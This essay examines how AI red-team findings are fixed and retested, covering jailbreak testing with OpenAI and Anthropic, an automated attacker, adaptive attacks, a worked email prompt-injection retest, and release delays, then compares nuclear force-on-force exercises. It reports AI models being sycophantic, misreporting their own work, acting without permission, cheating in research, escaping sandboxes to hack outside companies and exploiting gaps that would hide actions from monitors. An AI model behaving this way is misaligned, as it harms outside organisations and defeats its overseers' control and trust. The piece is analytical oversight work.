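From May to August 2025, AISI's testers worked with OpenAI to look for universal jailbreaks that would get biological weapons advice from ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, for example by closing routes by which harmful content could get in or out without triggering moderation. Others led it to correct how it enforced its policies, or to train its classifiers further. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports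 led to each kind of fix or how many remained open, so there is no resolution rate to compare with Cobalt's.

To speed up the search, OpenAI gave the testers help that no real attacker would have. It let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and it switched off account bans for them. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and its attempts set off many moderation flags. With bans switched on, OpenAI would probably have caught an ordinary attacker before they finished developing the attack.

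Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its classifiers, and the institutes found several ways past them. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) says that Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses, in which false annotations got text past the classifiers. In response to a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, it rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. When it published the account, it was still using another universal jailbreak, found by an automated system, to improve its defences.

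Both companies wrote their own accounts and had reason to present the partnerships as a success. NIST and UK AISI referred readers to the two posts, which suggests the institutes didn't object to them. NIST called the improvements "concrete".

In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem in the one it was given, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described the usual routine in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*: "They try to fix it, report something back to us." Such a report is useful, but it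 can't replace another attack by the testers.

### Training against an automated attacker

Human testers can't write enough attacks to train a model on. OpenAI therefore built GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, and used about as much computing power to train it as in some of its largest training runs of this kind. It trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and still completed the user's task. The task requirement was needed because a defender could otherwise have succeeded by refusing to do anything.

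OpenAI then used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. An early version of the attacker had found a new class of prompt injection whose success rate on GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the new series, it works less than 10% of the time. Across all of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, Sol fails 0.05% of the time. That would still mean 500 successful attacks per million attempts, and an average can hide a class of attack that works much more often.

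The 0.05% figure also measures resistance to GPT-Red, the attacker that helped train the model. Attackers that had no part in the training would be a stricter test. GPT-Red is still a strong attacker. In a replica of an earlier red-teaming challenge, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI says it also checked for lost capability and excessive refusals, and found that normal capabilities were unaffected.

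Flaws found by automated testing still have to be fixed separately. OpenAI reported the vending machine's weaknesses, but the new safeguards were still being tested when it published its results in July 2026.

### Using AI agents to find the fix

In an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for fixes for ten kinds of failure in which a model goes against what people want from it. These included deception, flattering agreement with the user, leaks of private information, and obedience to jailbreaks and prompt injections.

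Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests of that failure, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempts. They could continue for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model behaves well in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, so they gained little by doing well on two tests and neglecting a third. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%.

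The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The same could happen when someone fixes a model by training it on a single reported jailbreak.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, and the agents' best methods did better than those ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

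The check for side effects was fairly lenient. It covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and a method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval fell entirely below the original model's. For example, if the original model got 70% right on a hypothetical 300-question test, a trained model that got 60% would pass because the two intervals would still overlap. The check could also miss damage to other skills.

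Anthropic also tried the approach on a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for fixes and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic didn't test whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model may well get.

A monitor found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%). The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the kinds of cheating that model is worst at recognising. The method also needs a public test of the failure, which often won't exist if a red team has only just discovered it.

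### When the attacker adapts

A developer can easily block the exact prompt in a report by adding it to a filter's training data. A retest with the same prompt can then show an attack success rate of zero, but an attacker who notices the block will try something else.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, let their attackers revise each attempt in response to the defence and gave them plenty of computing power. Attacks then succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

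Most of the easy fixes failed against adaptive attacks. Two defences that relied on better instructions let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones. For one model that its developers had trained on known attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers. Filters strict enough to catch the successful attacks would have blocked many more harmless requests.

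Training can work better if developers generate new attacks against the model as it learns. Nasr and colleagues note that this has produced real robustness in image recognition, though only against the kinds of attack used in training. GPT-Red's self-play is similar, but OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it on GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 apparently faced an attacker that could revise its prompts but had stopped learning.

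More than 500 people also competed as human red-teamers in the study. On a selected set of cases, they collectively broke every defence, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of those cases. By contrast, OpenAI later found that GPT-Red easily beat human testers. The two studies used different models and rules, and a crowd of 500 succeeds if any one member does. A developer that can afford both kinds of attacker should use both.

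These success rates show that the defences can fail, but they don't measure the effort and resources an attack takes, which Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored. Making an attack harder is still worthwhile for an organisation that can't make it impossible.

### How much effort an attack takes

AISI measures the effort needed to jailbreak a system in expert hours. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but some now take much longer to break. Its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get biological weapons advice from the first, using a publicly known attack. For the second, they needed over seven hours and a new attack.

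Protection is uneven even within one model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the same model takes about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes progress in resisting jailbreaks mainly to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so one explains about 10% of the variation in the other).

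AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5 in 2026, but that test covered cyberattacks instead of biology, so the result doesn't show that progress has stopped. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it also depends on the attackers' tools. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If the testers' tools improve and the time stays the same, the safeguards have probably improved too.

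*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a comparison that tried 1,500 combinations of publicly known techniques on each model. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that resisted, the search had found none after more than $14,200 of spending. Other developers had already defended against these techniques, so a lack of known fixes doesn't explain the two weaker models' results.

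Seven hours is still less than one working day for an expert. An attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak only once and can then share it, so the developer also has to notice and fix it quickly.

### A retest with numbers

Suppose a red team hides an instruction in an email, and an AI agent that reads the email sends a customer's files to a stranger. The attack works in 40% of trials. The developer adds a filter and asks for a four-part retest. First, the testers repeat the original attack. Second, they try 20 variations that change the wording, language, file type or position of the instruction. Third, other testers who know how the filter works write attacks that the developer has never seen. Finally, the testers send ordinary requests to see how many the agent now refuses.

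| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, 100 trials | 40% succeed | 0% succeed |
| 20 variations, 10 trials each | 40% succeed | 25% succeed |
| Unseen attacks, 200 trials | 30% succeed | 28% succeed |
| Harmless requests, 1,000 trials | 1% refused | 4% refused |

The developer would have closed the finding if it had repeated only the original attack. But even with no successes in 100 trials, that attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

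The results on the variations show that the weakness is still there. An attacker who tries five variations, each with an independent 25% chance of working, succeeds at least once 76% of the time, down from 92% before the fix. The 25% average could also mean that 5 of the 20 variations work every time and the other 15 never do, in which case an attacker who finds one of the five will always succeed. The testers should therefore report results for each variation. The drop from 30% to 28% on unseen attacks is well within what chance would produce, so there is no good evidence that the filter helps against them.

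The filter also refuses more harmless requests than before, about 30,000 more per million. If the agent meets 100 of the varied attacks over the same period, the filter stops about 15 of them, or one for every 2,000 extra refusals. That might be acceptable if each attack could kill someone, but it isn't for most office software.

The finding should stay open, with the filter as a compensating measure. The developer could then narrow the agent's permissions so that it has to ask the user before sending files outside the company. If users wrongly approve one malicious transfer in ten, 2.5% of the varied attacks would succeed with both measures in place (25% × 10%), compared with 4% with the confirmation alone (40% × 10%). The filter would then prevent only 1.5 attacks in 100 and still refuse the same number of harmless requests, so the developer should probably narrow or remove it.

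The confirmation needs its own retest, because an attacker will try to make the transfer look routine. Testers should show the confirmation request to users who don't know about the test, and count the files that leave the company.

The testers should attack the product that customers use, with all its settings, to avoid the problem AISI had with GPT-5.5. They should also read a sample of the results themselves, because automated graders can be wrong in either direction. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored lower than its predecessor on handling hateful content, but the company found that the lower score came from requests to translate text, which its rules allow.

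The developer should then add the original attack and its variations to the tests for every new version, since retraining can bring back a fixed flaw. Anthropic did something similar after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in 2026. Its pre-release audits hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, so it added tests for it, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in newer models. It thinks updated training was responsible but couldn't identify a single root cause, and a developer has more reason to keep testing for a failure when it doesn't know why the failure went away.

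## When a fix would delay or cancel an AI release

Retraining a model to fix a red-team finding can take months, so the developer may have to postpone a launch. It then weighs the finding against lost revenue and the fear that a rival will release first. At the large AI developers, the company that would lose the money also decides whether the finding is serious enough to hold the release.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

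On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company came to release the update.

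OpenAI checked each update in several ways. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Expert testers talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

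OpenAI's update generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the testers didn't name it as the problem and none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impression and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

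Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same ratings. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them, so the result was weak evidence that the vibe checks were wrong.

Suppose one update in 20 has a serious flaw, and testers feel vaguely uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. When they report unease, the chance of a serious flaw rises from 5% to about 17% (0.04 ÷ 0.23). That is too low to justify cancelling the update but high enough to justify spending a week finding out what is bothering the testers. A week's delay would have done OpenAI little harm, because people were already using the previous version.

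The company fixed the problem quickly. It watched the update for two days, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the worst effects, and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test results looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. The promise became much harder to keep in September 2026.

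### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. On 28 September it announced that it wouldn't, because its researchers had raised concerns during internal tests. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but worse than its predecessor in two ways: it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

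*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made progress on "laziness", its term for a model slacking off when a task gets hard. But a model that persists through hard tasks may also keep going when it ought to stop and ask. If so, the safety flaw came partly from the same change that reduced laziness, and training away the flaw could make the product worse.

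News reports disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described a delay. Zeff wrote that the company was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. If OpenAI only delayed the release, this model still has to be fixed and retested. If it scrapped the release, the finding carries over to the next model and should stay open until that model passes the same tests. In November OpenAI still cited Astra as an example of a model it was holding back to meet its safety standards, which fits either account.

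The decision left OpenAI without a stronger product, and the news came out the day before its annual developer conference. OpenAI could still sell the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released.

The two faults that Jain described were regressions from GPT-6 Astra. But UK AISI had found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra itself was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies on). This is a reason to ask what standard OpenAI applied. If a company compares each new model only with the last one, its standards can fall without anyone deciding to lower them. For example, if it tolerates 10% more unauthorised actions in each release in return for a more useful model, such actions will be 61% more common after five releases (1.1⁵ = 1.61). A fixed limit, written down before the tests begin,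 would prevent this.

### Advice that a developer can decline

Apollo Research, an outside safety group, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, but Anthropic decided what to release. Fortune (2025) reported the advice in May, after Anthropic disclosed it in the safety report that came out with the finished model.

Apollo tested an earlier version of the model than the one Anthropic released, so it would be unfair to say that Anthropic overrode Apollo's advice. It is also unclear from those tests whether the released version had the faults Apollo found. Anthropic included a detailed alignment assessment in the report for the first time, covering a wide range of ways the model might act against people's wishes. This is useful evidence, but repeating Apollo's tests on the released version would have provided stronger evidence.

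Outsiders know about Apollo's advice because Anthropic published it. In the months before, Google and OpenAI had both faced criticism for publishing safety reports late or not at all. If an evaluator had warned either company about one of those models, the public might never have learned of the warning.

Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports a serious failure in a product that Meta had not released. These facts alone don't show that the tests stopped the release, because companies shelve products for many reasons, including cost and lack of interest. To credit the tests, an outsider would need to know when Meta got the result, when it decided not to release the product, and who made the decision.

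### When the tests reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, it became much harder for AI developers to dismiss a finding as hypothetical, because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

OpenAI switched off its models' usual safeguards for an internal test because it expected a sandbox (an isolated software environment) to contain them. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform and the first known victim. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its models were responsible.

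KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked a company during a test by the security start-up Irregular, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, one by guessing passwords and two with credentials it found in a public repository. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

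OpenAI's first fix after the Hugging Face incident cut only some of the connections through which a model in training or testing might reach the internet, and kept others for logging, performance metrics and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to escape a training environment that was supposed to be offline, and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

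This time, besides stopping the run, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It also set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service it had left connected. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI had evidently underestimated how much of the weakness remained after July, and it didn't learn this until another escape forced it to do a proper retest.

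OpenAI's training pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. It now trains its most advanced models with no internet access, and says it will do so until it has adequate safeguards.

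OpenAI also reported that its agents had found no route to the internet that they "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that took more effort, or easy ones that the monitors would have noticed. A fast agent can still do a lot in the two and a half hours after an alarm.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. Its developers had corrected the underlying mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't issued a new version, so ordinary users went months without the fix. The developers released updated versions after OpenAI reported the flaw.

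Two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had also examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said in October that they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI's statement also doesn't cover vulnerabilities outside its production safeguards, if there were any.

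### Who may stop, and who may restart

A model at OpenAI now goes through three stages. Staff train and test it in sandboxes during research, employees use it for practical work during internal deployment, and customers get it in external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026).

Reviews before the last stage make sense because the models that got out in July and September weren't about to be launched to customers. A review only before release would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

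It is less clear who has the final word. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" is a problem because, if the advisory group sees only the cases that managers send it, managers can avoid a second opinion when they expect the group to disagree. A better rule would require the group to review a case whenever a tester objects in writing or a model fails a test that the company named in advance.

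OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for what it does). Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make the arguments as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

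Even an imperfect safety case could shift the burden of proof. With GPT-4o, a few uneasy testers would have had to show that something was wrong. If OpenAI had required a safety case, the people who wanted to launch would have had to show that the model was safe, and "users liked it" would have been a weak argument. The risk is that a team under pressure writes a long document that nobody independent reads.

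Stopping should also be easier than restarting. 20 September 2026 was a Sunday, as was the day OpenAI realised that the GPT-4o update was going wrong. An engineer who has to track down an executive at the weekend may lose hours while an agent is loose on the internet. The engineer on call should be able to stop a training run for a day without asking anyone. False alarms will happen, and idle computers are expensive, but a company can work out that cost and compare it with the cost of a break-in.

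The decision to restart training can wait for a meeting. Before training resumes, someone outside the team that wants the model should confirm in writing that the fix passed a retest, using a pass mark set when the pause began. When OpenAI paused training in September, it said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That statement gave outsiders no test they could check. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. By then, it was too late for an outside evaluator who thought the repairs were inadequate to object.

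### A delay with no incident behind it

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model develops its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

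Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait gives staff time to find a fault in one model before it can affect the next. Two weeks may be too short to find a subtle fault, since UK AISI and OpenAI spent several months finding and repairing weaknesses in the safeguards on two models.

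UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers have switched from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Moving staff is better evidence of a change in priorities than an essay, because the company gives up the work they were doing before. Anthropic has also dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, but that figure means little without the number still open.

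Amodei called the six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of work produces about as much progress as twelve weeks did the year before. But Anthropic won't lose all of that progress, since Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing.

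If every company delayed by six weeks, none would lose ground to the others, which is a good reason for Amodei to want a law that also applies to his rivals. He proposes one that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety improves to match. A company that has already slowed down would naturally like its competitors to do the same, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

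Amodei still rejects a general halt to AI development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He may well mean it, but nobody outside the company can tell when that belief has changed, and the people who would have to change their minds have the most to lose. The commitment to review progress by January is more useful, because outsiders can at least ask then what Anthropic decided and why.

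### Does money decide?

Many people suspect that an AI developer will fix a flaw only if the repair doesn't hold up a launch. The record is mixed.

| Decision | Fits the suspicion | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good user ratings outweighed the testers' unease | Nobody had identified the flaw, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | An outside evaluator had advised against releasing an early version | Anthropic released a later version and published the advice |
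| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | It had another recent model to sell | It gave up a planned launch |
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | The pause was short, and another break-in would also have been bad for business | It stopped work on its most capable models, well beyond the run that had gone wrong |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Smaller-scale research continued | No incident forced the decision, and rivals were close behind |

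Both companies have delayed or given up a launch because of safety concerns, so it is false that they never do. It is more plausible that they do so only when the business can afford it. Astra's faults would have annoyed paying customers, who want to know what an agent has done and don't want it to act without permission, so OpenAI also had some commercial reason to act on its safety team's concerns. A better test would be a profitable model that users love and that mainly endangers other people. None of the five cases quite fits that description. OpenAI's release of GPT-4o comes closest, because users liked the model.

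Investors don't necessarily punish caution either. Anthropic had been a listed company for only 11 days when Amodei announced the delay, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. With the company worth around $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of very roughly $200 billion. This doesn't show that the delay caused the rise, because share prices move for many reasons and Amodei himself described the setbacks as "costly delays". But it is a counterexample to the claim that investors would never tolerate a six-week delay.

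The bigger difficulty is that companies choose most of what becomes public. Google disclosed its May break-ins in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Outsiders discover some cases themselves, as Hugging Face did, but it is much harder for them to discover that a manager overruled a tester when nothing visibly went wrong.

Selective disclosure can make companies seem much more responsive to safety objections than they are. Suppose that safety staff across the industry object to 20 launches, and their companies delay 8 and go ahead with the other 12. The companies announce 6 of the delays, which make them look responsible, and outsiders learn of 2 of the launches that went ahead. In the 8 cases the public knows about, companies listened 6 times, or 75%, but across all 20 they listened 8 times, or 40%.

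A developer could correct much of this without revealing technical secrets. Each year it could publish how many times its own testers or outside evaluators advised against a launch, how many of those launches went ahead anyway, and in how many of these the problem was fixed and retested first.

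## Regulators who can require a fix

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to act on a red team's finding, but US nuclear plant operators have much less choice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock armed attacks on their plants and can even order a shutdown. Bank supervisors and CISA can also require fixes, and new AI laws include parts of the same approach.

### How a mock attack works

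Every nuclear plant must be able to defeat a standard attacker, which the NRC calls the design basis threat. It sets the number of attackers and their weapons, equipment and tactics. The details are secret, but operators know in advance how strong an attack their guards must stop, so they can't call a test unfair just because the attackers were clever. The FAA, by contrast, couldn't penalise airlines over its Red Team's results because the tests went beyond the agreed criteria.

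A 2005 law requires the NRC to hold a mock attack, which it calls a force-on-force exercise, at each plant at least once every three years. In the format that NRC staff described in early 2026, inspectors visit for two weeks. In the first, they tour the site, study the guards' plan and work through possible attacks on paper. They then write scenarios aimed at likely weak points. The mock attackers rehearse for the next two weeks, and during that time the operator can object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the standard threat. It is better to raise these objections before the exercise, when neither side knows the result.

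In the second week, the attackers carry out the plan with laser guns and simulated explosives. They try to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. One group of guards fights them while another protects the real plant. The exercise counts as ineffective if the attackers disable the whole target set.

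### Eight failures, all rated minor

The NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections with 33 exercises in 2025, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The defence was effective in 30 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Since 2018 it has been ineffective in eight exercises, with no more than two in any year.

The NRC rated all eight Green, the lowest of its four levels, which means "very low" security significance, even though each attack, if real, would probably have damaged the core or exposed the spent fuel. NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), a chapter of its inspection manual, made the Green rating automatic from January 2026. But it also required inspectors to review the operator's repairs and the NRC to run another exercise, which matters more than the rating for getting a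 weakness fixed.

If inspectors find a deficiency, they stay at the plant until the operator has put compensating measures in place, according to NRC (2013). The agency then reviews the long-term plan and may issue violations. The report for 2025 is less definite, stating that operators establish such measures "when appropriate".

A 2006 GAO report described an inspection its auditors had watched, in which some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises. In two of the exercises, attackers reached their targets, though it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" those attackers. Some guards had left positions that covered the hole the attackers had made in the perimeter. The NRC required extra security equipment immediately, and its inspectors stayed until the operator had installed it.

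The operator told GAO that it spent another $37 million on security over the next six months. It raised guard posts for a better view, demolished buildings that attackers could hide behind, and added cameras and guards inside. The NRC then ran a second inspection and concluded that the site had adequately defended itself. A red team with no regulator behind it would have struggled to get a manager to spend that much so quickly. The two results aren't fully comparable, because problems with the laser equipment had spoiled part of the first inspection. But the operator had to show that the new defences worked, which TSA's offices rarely had to do.

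Ordinary security violations get less attention. According to a GAO follow-up note, NRC inspectors don't later check every violation to see whether the operator has corrected it.

The number of violations is also a poor guide to progress. The NRC recorded 119 findings of very low significance in 170 security inspections at power plants in 2024, and 59 in 156 inspections in 2025. Plants may have improved, particularly in cybersecurity, but in June 2025 the agency told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items at each plant unless the plant's performance was deficient. Smaller samples would produce fewer findings even if security at the plants had not changed.

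### When taking part was voluntary

The NRC's earlier programme ran from 1991 to 2001. No law or regulation required it, but every operator agreed to take part. A plant could expect a test about once every eight years. Operators got up to 12 months' notice, and many used it to prepare.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) analysed the reports on 80 inspections. In 45 of them, the plant had strengthened its defences for the test with extra training, guards, barriers or defensive positions. Ten of these plants (22%) lost at least one exercise, compared with 19 (54%) of the 35 that used only the defences in their security plans. An NRC official told GAO that the reports left out many cases of extra guards, so some of the 35 had probably added guards too, and the real gap may be wider.

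An operator could send the extra guards home after the test, because the NRC could enforce only the security plan and the extra guards weren't in it. The US Department of Energy, which runs mock attacks on its own nuclear sites, had a better rule. A site could improve its defences before a test, but the improvements then became part of its security plan, and inspectors came back to check that they were still there.

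Repairs were also slow. The NRC took an average of 98 days to send its report, which gave the operator an average of 51 more days to make a permanent repair. A plant with a serious weakness needed temporary protection during those five months.

The official in charge of the programme told GAO that the tests had never used the attackers' full strength because he thought too many plants would have lost, which might have ended the programme. His fear was reasonable for a programme that operators could leave, but without full-strength tests the NRC never learned whether plants could stop the attack they were supposed to withstand.

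In a letter defending these exercises, the NRC said they "were not pass-fail exams" and were meant to find weaknesses that needed correcting. That aim was sensible, but an agency pursuing it shouldn't hold back the attacks most likely to reveal weaknesses.

### Arguing about the attacker

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC suspended the exercises to redesign them and revised the standard attacker. In January 2003 it sent operators a draft that described a tougher attacker. Their trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to the inclusion of a violent insider. It estimated that defending against one of these weapons would initially cost each site $1 million to $7 million, plus up to $2 million a year.

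NRC staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped several weapons. They kept one weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s, but the commissioners removed it. GAO concluded that the process created the appearance of industry influence on what should have been an analysis of intelligence. NRC officials replied that they hadn't made changes solely because of industry's views. Some of the objections failed. For instance, the staff kept the violent insider, though the commissioners let plants reduce that risk by screening employees.

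Cost is a legitimate consideration, since a private company can't be ready to fight an army. The NRC's mistake was to have the same staff ask about cost while they were still assessing what terrorists could do. The NRC told GAO that it had combined the two steps to save time after the 2001 attacks and would separate them in future.

The industry also supplied the attackers. In 2004 its institute chose Wackenhut, which already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, found that both organisations had taken reasonable steps to keep the attackers and guards apart. But the steps were voluntary, the NRC couldn't enforce them, and nobody could rule out that the attackers and guards shared plans. It also found that NRC staff hadn't told the commissioners about an Energy Department offer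 to supply attackers. The office thought that NRC inspectors seemed able to detect cheating, so the conflict of interest doesn't prove that the exercises were rigged.

### The operators take over

In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to stop leading the exercises and let operators run them. The agency was already under pressure from a new law and a presidential order to reduce the burden of regulation. In April 2026 the commissioners agreed to much of what the institute wanted.

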